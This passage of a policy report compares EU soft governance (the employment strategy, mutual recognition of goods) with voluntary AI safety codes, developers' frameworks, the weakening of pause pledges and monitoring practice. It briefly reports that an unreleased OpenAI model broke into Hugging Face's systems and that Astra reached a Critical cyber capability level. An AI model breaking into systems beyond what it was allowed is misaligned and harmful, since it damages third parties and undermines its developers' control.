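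Policymakers in Belgium, Spain and Sweden had come to describe their problems in similar terms. Many had shifted from talking mainly about high unemployment to talking about low employment among women, older people, the young and immigrants. All the Belgian interviewees and 70 per cent of the Swedish ones said the strategy had influenced how their country formulated policy, and the Spanish figure was close to the Swedish one. López-Santana calls this a framing effect, in which the EU influences what governments regard as a problem and which solutions they consider. But national policies did not converge, because governments fitted the shared ideas into different existing institutions.

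Only 25 per cent of the Swedish interviewees, 21 per cent of the Belgians and one person in Spain mentioned peer pressure. As with impact assessment, this is weak support for Knill and Lenschow's view that officials conform because others are watching. The interviews are limited evidence, because people who work on a strategy may overrate its influence and can't know what their government would have done without it.

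*Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination* (Borrás and Radaelli, 2010) reviewed 52 academic articles on the method, 19 of them about employment, and found a similar pattern. Twenty-five articles reported that information had spread or that governments had learned something, 14 reported "cheap talk", and only eight reported convergence, with some articles reporting more than one effect. However, 29 of the 52 contained no original data and only one used explicitly quantitative methods, so the count is better evidence of scholars' views than of government behaviour.

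### Policy changes and recommendations

Copeland and ter Haar tried to measure decisions directly by recording 1,051 references to the strategy's guidelines in the national plans of ten countries from 2005 to 2009. In 165 references, the government only acknowledged that a goal was important. Another 370 described preparations, such as discussion papers and working groups, and 516 described changes to policy, including new laws, agreements between unions and employers, and codes of conduct.

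They also checked whether governments acted on recommendations received from 2007 onwards. The ten countries received recommendations on a total of 61 topics and made at least one policy change on 35 of them, or 57 per cent. Britain acted on all three of its topics and Germany on one of six.

The 57 per cent alone does not show that recommendations made governments act. It has to be compared with how often governments changed policy overall. The guidelines covered 25 topics, which makes 250 combinations of topic and country. Copeland and ter Haar's figures show at least one policy change in 156 of these, or 62 per cent, whether or not the government had received a recommendation. The comparison is rough, because the 62 per cent covers five years and the 57 per cent only three. Recommendations also targeted areas where governments had been doing little, so even an average response might be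 an improvement.

*A toothless bite?* (2013), the journal version of the study, is more negative than the conference paper. It concludes that it was hard to get governments to move beyond their own priorities and calls the strategy a weak governance tool.

### Separating the strategy from everything else

A government might spend more on training because of the strategy, because a new party has won an election, or because a growing economy has left it with more money. Borrás and Radaelli consider it virtually impossible to establish what would have happened without the method. *Convergence and Europeanisation* (van Vliet, 2011) is the most careful attempt to get round this problem. It compares the 15 countries that were EU members before 2004 with seven rich countries outside the EU: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. A worldwide trend towards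 active measures should have affected both groups.

| Active measures as a share of spending on labour market policy | 1995 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| EU average | 33.5% | 40.0% |
| Average of the seven other countries | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| Standard deviation in the EU (percentage points) | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| Standard deviation in the other countries (percentage points) | 8.5 | 9.5 |

EU governments moved in the direction the guidelines recommended, while the non-EU governments did not. But EU countries became slightly less alike, so the strategy may have changed the direction of policy without producing convergence.

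The EU average also depends heavily on two countries. The active share rose by 34 percentage points in Italy and by 26.5 in Britain, while it fell in six other countries. Without Italy and Britain, the average increase is just under 3 points instead of 6.5. Van Vliet attributes the Italian change to pressure from the strategy, but the British one to domestic politics. The Labour government elected in 1997 introduced programmes to get people into work, and it was influenced more by the United States than by the EU.

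Van Vliet then used data from 1985 to 2005 to estimate the strategy's effect, controlling for other influences including unemployment, national income, the budget balance, openness to trade, the parties in government, formal councils of unions and employers, and preparation for the euro. Countries in the strategy devoted 1.79 percentage points more of their labour market spending to active measures than they otherwise would have. In Germany this would be about €813 million a year at 2000 prices. The strategy had no clear effect on active spending per unemployed person.

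The 1.79-point estimate is fragile. It is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only because van Vliet tested solely for an increase, and it would narrowly miss that level in a test that also allowed for a decrease. Part of the later rise may also have been a recovery, because governments preparing for the euro had cut active programmes particularly hard between 1993 and 1997.

Within the EU, governments that took part in more peer reviews about active labour market measures later spent a slightly larger share on them, but governments that received more recommendations did not. Van Vliet and Koster (2011), in *Europeanization and the political economy of active labour market policies*, interpret the first result as evidence of mutual learning. But it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and governments already interested in active measures may have been keener to attend.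 The second result is also hard to interpret, because recommendations tended to go to the countries that spent least.

### Learning and ammunition

Finland's reform of its employment services is an example of learning by officials. According to research that van Vliet cites, the Finns wanted to give unemployed people more individual help, and they drew on practices from Sweden, the Netherlands, Denmark and Austria that had come up in peer reviews. They combined and adapted these practices, which is a stronger outcome than Bulmer and Padgett predict.

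Radaelli found in 2003 that governments had learned little from one another or from local experience. One reason may be that officials often treated the plans and reviews as negotiations, in which admitting failure weakens a government's position.

The strategy also affected policy by giving domestic groups arguments to use against their opponents. In Sweden, opposition parties and employers' organisations cited the recommendations on labour taxes to discredit the Social Democratic government's policies. López-Santana reports that the government was reforming the tax system by the time of the study, and that people attributed the change partly to the EU's message. Few Swedish interviewees mentioned pressure from other governments, but the recommendations still had an effect because domestic groups with their own reasons for wanting lower taxes cited them.

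Governments can use the same tactic. Van Vliet mentions a Dutch social democratic minister who cited the guidelines to support expensive active programmes. Stiller and van Gerven also study this strategic use by the Dutch and German governments in *The European Employment Strategy and National Core Executives*. Schreurs (2025) finds in *Usages of 'soft' EU labour law* that the effect of the EU's minimum wage directive also depends on domestic political strategies and power relations.

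The Swedish and Dutch examples help explain why shared guidelines did not produce similar policies. Employers and opposition parties in Sweden used the strategy to argue for lower taxes, and a Dutch minister used it to argue for more spending. Both could quote it accurately because the guidelines covered so much. The strategy can influence policy in this way only if someone in the country wants the change. Borrás and Radaelli report research suggesting that the method has less impact where the main political actors already agree about policy, since nobody then gains much by citing the EU.

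### Plans that relabelled existing policy

The method's main failure was in the national plans, which governments wrote themselves. Many governments presented existing policies as responses to the guidelines. Copeland and ter Haar note that governments tended to recycle national programmes, emphasise whatever matched EU priorities and play down the rest. The researchers had to remove policies that appeared in more than one year's plan to avoid counting them twice.

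Borrás and Radaelli describe a study of France and Germany on social inclusion, another policy area that used the open method. It found that the major reforms in the two countries' plans had begun before the method was introduced, and that only a small minority of the people involved in national policy knew the plans existed. *Reflections on the European Employment Strategy* reports general agreement among its contributors that a reader of British employment policy documents would hardly know there was a European strategy.

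This differs from nominal adoption because many of the policies in the employment plans were real. Governments credited them to a strategy that had not caused them, so a researcher who counts the policies will overstate the strategy's effect. All self-reports have this problem, including those that AI developers publish under the Hiroshima code.

### Was convergence the wrong test?

Some scholars reply that the method was never supposed to make policies alike. Borrás and Radaelli trace this defence to the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who see the open method as a way to experiment. When nobody knows how to solve a problem, a central authority has no good rule to impose, so governments should try different solutions, compare the results and spread what works. Differences between countries are useful in such a system, and sanctions could discourage governments from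 trying anything new. Radaelli likewise expected the method to make Europe more diverse even if it were applied perfectly.

The defence is a good answer to critics whose only objection is that national policies stayed different. Finland took what it needed from four countries, and EU governments as a group shifted towards active measures while choosing different mixes of them. Borrás and Radaelli also argue that judging the method by the standards of EU law is unfair, because governments would not have accepted sanctions in these fields.

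But the Lisbon summit did name convergence as an aim, and the strategy's designers gave it features that suit convergence better than experimentation, such as common targets and monitoring from above. Borrás and Radaelli conclude that these features hindered experimentation, and that convergence suffered because there was no effective response to governments that ignored the guidelines. They recommend deciding which purpose the method should serve in each field, based on how uncertain the solution is and how much countries would gain from coordinating.

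The defence also does little to excuse the relabelling. An experiment requires governments to try something, report honestly whether it worked and change course if it did not. A plan that presents an old policy as new gives no evidence of whether a new policy worked, and a government that wants to look successful has little reason to report a failure.

If the strategy had worked as a system of experiments, EU governments should have moved towards the most effective programmes faster than other countries. A review of about a hundred European evaluations, summarised by van Vliet, found that employment services and incentives for private employers helped people into work, that training had modest effects at most, and that creating public jobs was harmful. Between 1995 and 2002, employment services rose from 18.9 to 21.3 per cent of active spending in the EU, and from 32.4 to 37.3 per cent in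 the seven other countries. This comparison gives no sign that EU governments were learning faster, but it is only a rough test, because the review appeared later and the figures do not separate private incentives from public job creation.

The AI institutes' first joint test was closer to a real experiment than most of the national plans were, because the teams worked out why their scores disagreed. The teams were measuring the same thing and had little to lose by admitting an error, whereas a government reporting on its own employment policy was also defending its record.

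## Voluntary codes for AI developers: the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code

AI developers that report on their own safety work also have a reason to present it favorably. Two international codes rely on such reports, and neither carries penalties. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promise to publish the level of risk they would refuse to accept and the safeguards that will keep their models below it. The Hiroshima code, which the G7 agreed in 2023, covers more subjects, and developers report through the OECD on how they apply it.

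Governments arranged both codes, but the codes cover only what developers do. Developers' practices could therefore become more alike while national policies remain as different as before.

### What developers promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government named 16 companies that had agreed to them, among them Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Zhipu AI from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.)

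Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit in France. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A developer sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons. The developer then checks whether a model has reached any of its thresholds, and explains which safeguards would bring the risk back below the threshold. If no safeguards would, the developer promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

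Developers write their own thresholds. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one, but no particular body is responsible for assessing this or for deciding whether a framework is good enough. Developers may change their frameworks if they publish their reasons. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

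The companies also affirmed a list of current best practices, including testing by outside experts and labelling AI-generated images. The list covers the same eight subjects, in the same order, as the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. An agreement announced by two other governments thus reproduced an American text almost intact, which Bulmer and Padgett would call emulation. The thresholds came from the companies themselves. Anthropic had published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and METR notes that several others followed voluntarily, so some of the frameworks did not result from the Seoul summit.

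### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 signatories have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI have published nothing.

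METR's count dates from late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, covers two of these six companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). It found in July 2026 that neither had published a framework. Mistral may have a confidential one, because it signed the EU code of practice, whose signatories must give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

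The Future of Life Institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

### When would a developer stop?

The most demanding part of the Seoul commitments is the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds. The three leading developers have all loosened their versions of this promise.

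| Developer | Earlier position | Later position | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause development and deployment if safeguards are not ready for the next capability level | Will not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone | Some commitments apply only if it is confident that rivals are doing the same |
| OpenAI | No release above "medium risk" | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | Might release a "critical risk" model if a rival already had |
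| Google DeepMind | No provision for comparing its risks with those of rivals | Assesses risk "holistically" and balances safety with innovation | May justify a release by how little risk it adds to what rivals have released |

The account of Anthropic's original promise comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 because, it argued, catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

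OpenAI made its change in April 2025, saying it would consider releasing "high risk" models once it had taken steps to reduce the danger (Fortune, 2025). This may be a smaller change than it sounds, since a high-risk model with good safeguards might pose only a medium risk in use. The allowance for rivals is harder to defend as a safety measure, because the existence of one dangerous model does not make a second one safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does require safeguards for a Critical-level model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

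*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. In version 2.0, the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research included an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates.

Anthropic has moved the other way on this threshold. It now considers the threshold reached if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, effective computing power that normally grows ninefold in a year would grow 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one. The threshold is unusually precise, but reaching it no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. The company plans to run research projects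 on security, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and publish a report with outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole.

xAI made its framework vaguer at an awkward moment. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August had no such thresholds. The company had also promised to let outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. In the final version it "may" do the second, and there is no longer any commitment to the first.

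The Seoul signatories agreed to explain changes like these. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic explained its changes at length, so it kept this promise, but its new position is hard to reconcile with the promise to stop.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and accused the companies of moving the goalposts (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). On pausing, developers have converged toward weaker promises.

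The disagreement over Anthropic's argument is about how rivals would respond to a pause. If they would carry on regardless, the careful developer would lose its influence by pausing, and safety would improve little. But Stelling and colleagues point out that when each company measures itself against the others, any company that lowers its standards also lowers the benchmark for the rest. A rule that binds everyone would ease this problem, as it would with cross-border pollution. Anthropic, whose own policy is voluntary, concedes that the best solution would be for third parties to oversee every leading developer, probably through regulation.

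### A model reaches OpenAI's highest threshold

Events at OpenAI in August 2026 tested whether a framework affects what a developer does. On 7 August OpenAI judged that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also begun to monitor more of its training and testing, which took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

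On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). The release came 27 days after the company's first warning.

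This comes closer to passing Radaelli's function test than any of the evidence on impact assessment. After the judgement of 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools, so the threshold changed what the company did. The pause is weaker evidence, because OpenAI attributed it to the break-in and its own rapid research progress as well as to the threshold.

OpenAI also set the threshold, decided when Astra had reached it and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. The company says it wants to extend the old rules. But if a developer revises its rules just as a model reaches the highest level they define, outsiders will find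 it hard to tell whether the developer is learning from experience or relaxing the rules to accommodate the model.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Companies have had longer to act on their promises to the White House. Fifteen made them in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. For the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they asked whether the company secured the weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited employees' access.

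Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, 480 answers each, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 answers (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as the one to "empower" trust and safety teams.

The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied more between promises than between companies. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American AI institute.

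The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that produced either. Among the eight that did, the average was 84 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this, 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the first can be right. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five got the full three points, so all 16 together had at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21 per cent.

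A low score on security may also reflect secrecy, since a company that describes its defences in detail helps attackers. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The study therefore can't distinguish companies that broke a promise from those that kept it without publishing evidence. It also has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show that the promises changed how companies behaved.

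The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that exchanges safety practices, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. This gap is consistent with Knill and Lenschow's prediction that regular contact spreads good practice. But differences between the companies' businesses may explain it better, since the members include the main developers of advanced models, for whom the promises were written, while some of the other companies hardly develop models at all.

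### How much do the frameworks commit developers to?

Wang and colleagues scored published evidence of conduct. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the text of the 12 safety frameworks. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

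Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18. The standard is deliberately high, and aviation has had decades to develop its practices. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion. Most developers could therefore promise much more by copying one another, which is what best-practice transfer should bring about.

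Companies have copied the general outline of these frameworks most. Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. They also share gaps. None scored as much as 25 per cent for defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could check, and the median for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6 per cent. Some practices have hardly spread. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for its formal risk committee of senior managers, while Meta scored 25 per cent, Amazon 10 per cent and the other nine companies zero.

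G42 came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism. They also suggest that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

A study of documents can't detect that difference. A company with careful staff and a short framework may score below one with a long framework that nobody follows. xAI promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually publish them. The scores also record only whether a process exists, not whether it works, so a developer could earn credit for a clear threshold set far too high.

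### Are developers becoming more alike?

The Future of Life Institute's index is the newest broad assessment. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including test results, safety incidents, whistleblowing policies and military work as well as frameworks. Seven outside experts read evidence the institute gathered up to 3 June 2026 and graded each company in the subjects they knew best. Five of the nine companies also answered a survey.

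The table shows each company's overall result and its participation in the two codes. The scores follow the American grading scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

| Developer | Country | Grade and score | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
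| Google DeepMind | UK, owned by a US company | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | No | No | No |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | No | No | No |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | Yes | No | No |

Signing in Seoul is a poor predictor of a company's score. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but published no framework, average 0.61, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, average 0.67. The five companies that published a framework average 1.78, but publishing one earns credit in the index, and xAI failed despite having one.

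Developers' grades have also moved apart. Eight of the companies had a grade in the previous index, from late 2025. Since then four have fallen, three have stayed the same and only Meta has risen. With letters converted to numbers on the grading scale, the standard deviation rises from about 0.6 to 0.85. This somewhat exaggerates the change, because an F counts as zero and xAI narrowly missed a D−. The institute also added two indicators, on incidents and military work. Still, there is no sign of convergence over these months, as the leaders lost little ground while several weaker companies fell further behind.

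Practice differs even between the leaders. Anthropic has a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, designed around Californian and EU law. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed to exchange information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum said in February 2026 that members had exchanged such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what.

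The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to take companies' official statements as true. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they wished. Some indicators don't measure safety practice, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or supported a call to ban superintelligence. The index can detect a broken public promise or a known incident, but a company that hides its failures well could still get a respectable grade.

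### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 code contains 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and technical standards. Companies signed the White House promises but did not sign this code. Instead, since February 2025 they have been able to answer a common questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. An OECD analysis in September 2025 drew on reports from 20 organisations.

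Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted a report by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not taken part, although all three are based in G7 countries. Two of those three had failing grades, so judging the industry by these reports would probably give too favourable a view of it.

The questionnaire makes the reports easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks, which each company organises in its own way. The Future of Life Institute calls the questionnaire the first globally standardised way for developers to disclose their safety practices in comparable detail. But when asked how they test for dangerous capabilities, one developer might list its tests and their results, while another might describe its general approach. Impact assessments varied in the same way, despite sharing a name. The institute's index records only whether a company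 has submitted a substantive report. To compare the reports properly, researchers would have to score each answer against fixed criteria, as Stelling and colleagues did with the frameworks.

Even if the developers' answers were comparable, they would still be self-reported. Under the European Employment Strategy, officials from other countries at least reviewed national practice and could ask awkward questions. The Hiroshima process relies mainly on reputation, and a developer's reputation is at risk only if someone reads its report closely and knows enough about the company to notice what is missing.

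### Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. Public safety promises by developers had therefore spread well beyond the United States and its allies. The Chinese companies may have imitated the Seoul commitments, or they may have responded independently to the same technology.

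The spread is much less evident in published frameworks. METR lists six Seoul signatories that have published none, including all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and have no published framework either. Z.ai's chief executive has personally endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which none of the leaders of the three top-ranked companies has done. Yet Z.ai has not published the thresholds it promised for its own models. In Pollitt's terms, Chinese and Western developers have converged more in talk than in decisions.

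Chinese developers may be doing safety work despite the missing documents. Western developers publish frameworks partly because governments have largely left them to regulate themselves, while national laws, local rules and technical standards already shape what Chinese developers do and disclose. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to these rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies by Western habits. The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. But they thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected China's regulations, and criticised the companies for leaving the gravest risks to the government.

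### Likeness among developers and likeness among regulators

Similar practices among AI developers would be weak evidence that national regulators are converging. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Seoul commitments, report under the Hiroshima code and have signed the EU code of practice. A researcher who measured agreement between governments by counting participants in each code would count the same three companies each time and overstate the agreement. Each company can use one set of internal procedures for all three codes, whether or not the governments behind them agree on policy.

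Developers under the same government can also differ widely. Anthropic has the highest score in the index and xAI has one of the lowest, although both are American. The gap between them is 2.01 points, nearly as large as the 2.33-point gap across all nine companies. Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU, which has gone further than most in regulating AI. National policy evidently leaves companies a lot of discretion, at least while the main rules are new.

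Developers also influence governments. GovAI reports that the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. If several legislatures borrow from the same few frameworks, their laws may resemble one another even if no official has studied a foreign regulator. Bulmer and Padgett's scale does not obviously cover this case, because the template would come from a company rather than another government.

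Once such laws exist, the voluntary frameworks may become a worse guide to what regulators require. Anthropic focuses its Responsible Scaling Policy on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and deals with additional legal requirements in separate documents, so the policy could stay the same even if two countries required quite different things of the company.

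## Mutual recognition: from goods in the single market to AI test results

A developer that must pass different safety tests in two countries would save time if each government accepted the other's results. EU governments have had a similar arrangement for goods, called mutual recognition, since 1979. It lets a government admit products made to another country's rules while keeping its own, so markets can open without national laws becoming more alike.

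### A liqueur too weak for Germany

The rule comes from a dispute over blackcurrant liqueur. Rewe, a German retailer, wanted to import Cassis de Dijon from France, where shops freely sold it at 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. The office that ran Germany's federal spirits monopoly refused permission because German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent.

In the European Court of Justice's *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the German government defended its minimum alcohol content for drinks by arguing that weak drinks build up a tolerance to alcohol more easily than strong ones. The judges replied that Germans could already buy a very wide range of weak drinks and usually diluted many of the strong ones. The government also argued that the minimum protected consumers against unfair practices, since high taxes made alcohol the most expensive ingredient and a producer could gain an advantage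 by using less of it. The judges thought a label showing the drink's strength and origin would deal with that.

The judges saw no valid reason to keep out a drink that producers had lawfully made and sold in another member state. A country could still enforce its own rule where this was necessary for purposes such as public health, consumer protection, fair trading or tax supervision. The judgment never uses the phrase "mutual recognition", but the Commission soon turned the ruling into a general policy that goods lawfully sold in one member state may be sold in any other, unless a public interest justifies a restriction.

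The ruling covered only imports, so Germany could keep its 25 per cent alcohol minimum for liqueurs made at home. The German government had warned the Court that the lowest limit in any member state would then become the common standard. The judges never really answered this prediction and only denied that a compulsory minimum was essential to fair trading.

### A legal duty that leaves rules different

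Mutual recognition is binding law, although it often appears in lists of soft law, alongside guidelines and peer review, because no central body writes a common rule for the product. Rewe relied on the treaty in a German court, and a government that refuses goods without a good reason acts illegally. The European Commission's *REFIT Evaluation* (2017) does call recognition a right for companies to invoke and "not an obligation on Member States". This means that a company has to claim recognition, and the authority then has to justify any refusal.

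The European Employment Strategy was supposed to bring national policies closer together, whereas recognition makes convergence less necessary. A study that compared legal limits, as Holzinger and colleagues did for pollution, would have found French and German liqueur rules just as different after the judgment as before, even though the same bottle was now on sale in both countries.

In a chapter summarised by Tömmel and Verdun (2009) in *Innovative Governance in the European Union*, the political scientist Susanne Schmidt argues that mutual recognition shifts the burden of national differences from making rules to applying them. Governments no longer have to negotiate a common standard, but their officials must judge foreign products case by case. The Commission had to build up support structures and networks of national officials to help these officials. Pelkmans (2007) calls recognition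 ingenious but "very demanding in actual practice".

### Why recognition needs managing

An official who allows a foreign product onto the market relies on another country's rules and on the people who enforce them. Schmidt (2008) therefore treats trust between member states as a precondition for mutual recognition, and a race to the bottom as one of the dangers of recognition.

EU governments have seldom recognised each other's rules on trust alone. Nicolaïdis and Schmidt (2007), in *Mutual Recognition on “Trial”*, describe the usual practice as "managed" recognition. Governments first agreed on minimum standards. They then limited what recognition covered, left some control with the country where the product or service was sold, and monitored the results.

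In 2004 the Commission proposed a directive on services that left out most of these precautions. A firm working temporarily in another member state would generally have followed the rules of its home country. The proposal covered a wide range of services and set no minimum standards beforehand, though it required national authorities to cooperate. Ten countries joined the EU that year, most of them much poorer than the existing members, and opponents warned that Polish plumbers would undercut local workers. The directive that governments agreed in 2006 didn't mention mutual recognition.

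Nicolaïdis and Schmidt note that standards did not seem to have fallen in the sectors that already used recognition. This is reassuring about managed recognition, but it provides little evidence about the unmanaged kind that the Commission had proposed.

They also explain why mutual recognition is harder for services than for goods. An importer can measure the alcohol in a liqueur, but most rules on services concern how people work, including their training. An AI evaluation is more like a service, because a score means little to someone who doesn't know how the testers got it.

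### How often recognition fails

Nobody knows how often mutual recognition fails, because nobody records when a product crosses a border without trouble. The European Commission could count only some of the failures. Companies made 195 complaints between 2009 and 2016. Governments had to report every refusal, but only six did. They reported 3,918, about 80 per cent of them from Portugal, so the total reflects which governments reported more than how often governments refused goods. The Commission had also long asked governments to include in new technical rules a clause admitting goods lawfully sold elsewhere. Of 2,168 draft rules from 2012 to 2014, only 205 (9 per cent) had one.

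In a 2016 consultation, 68 per cent of respondents had tried to use mutual recognition to enter a market. The Commission reported that half of them were refused, but its chart suggests a higher share. The chart shows that 53 per cent were refused, 15 per cent were not and 32 per cent gave no answer. Since the first two figures add up to the 68 per cent that had tried, those that gave no answer were probably those that had not. That would mean 78 per cent of those that tried were refused. However, only 91 companies took part, and those with a grievance had more reason to do so.

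Companies seldom challenge a country's refusal to admit their product. Jan (2020), in *Increasing Legal Certainty without Trust*, quotes Commission estimates that adapting a product to another country's rules costs €23,000 on average, while challenging a refusal costs about €32,000. The answers behind these estimates varied enormously, but the averages help explain why 86 per cent of companies in the consultation said they would adapt a product if national rules kept it out. Some large companies design a single product to meet the strictest requirements in the EU. Products can therefore become more alike when recognition fails, even if national laws remain different.

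Some refusals of mutual recognition have a good reason. Britain, then a member, required flame-resistant chemicals in upholstered furniture, while other countries restricted the same chemicals to protect the environment, so one manufacturer had to keep two separate stocks. Neither side was obviously wrong, and more trust in each other's inspectors would not have removed the conflict.

The EU tried to make mutual recognition work better with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/515* (2019), which has applied since April 2020. A company can now declare in a standard form that its goods are lawfully on sale in another member state, and an authority that still refuses them must explain why. The company can take a refusal to SOLVIT, a problem-solving service run by national administrations, and SOLVIT can then ask the Commission for an opinion.

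Jan calls the recognition of goods "still a failure" and argues that clearer procedures can't supply the missing trust. This was a prediction, published only three months after the regulation took effect, and the later evidence is indirect. In *Free Movement of Goods* (2024), the employers' lobby BusinessEurope asked for another revision so that governments would "properly implement and enforce the principle". According to the European Commission's *The Single Market* (2025), about 15 per cent of the national rules notified between 2022 and 2024 raised concerns as possible barriers, though this figure doesn't measure how often recognition failed. In *Single market focus areas for enforcement* (2026), the Commission promises to pursue national labelling rules that obstruct trade, through legal proceedings if necessary. Mutual recognition still depends on enforcement, even though a court has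 backed it for 47 years.

### Rules, certificates and test results

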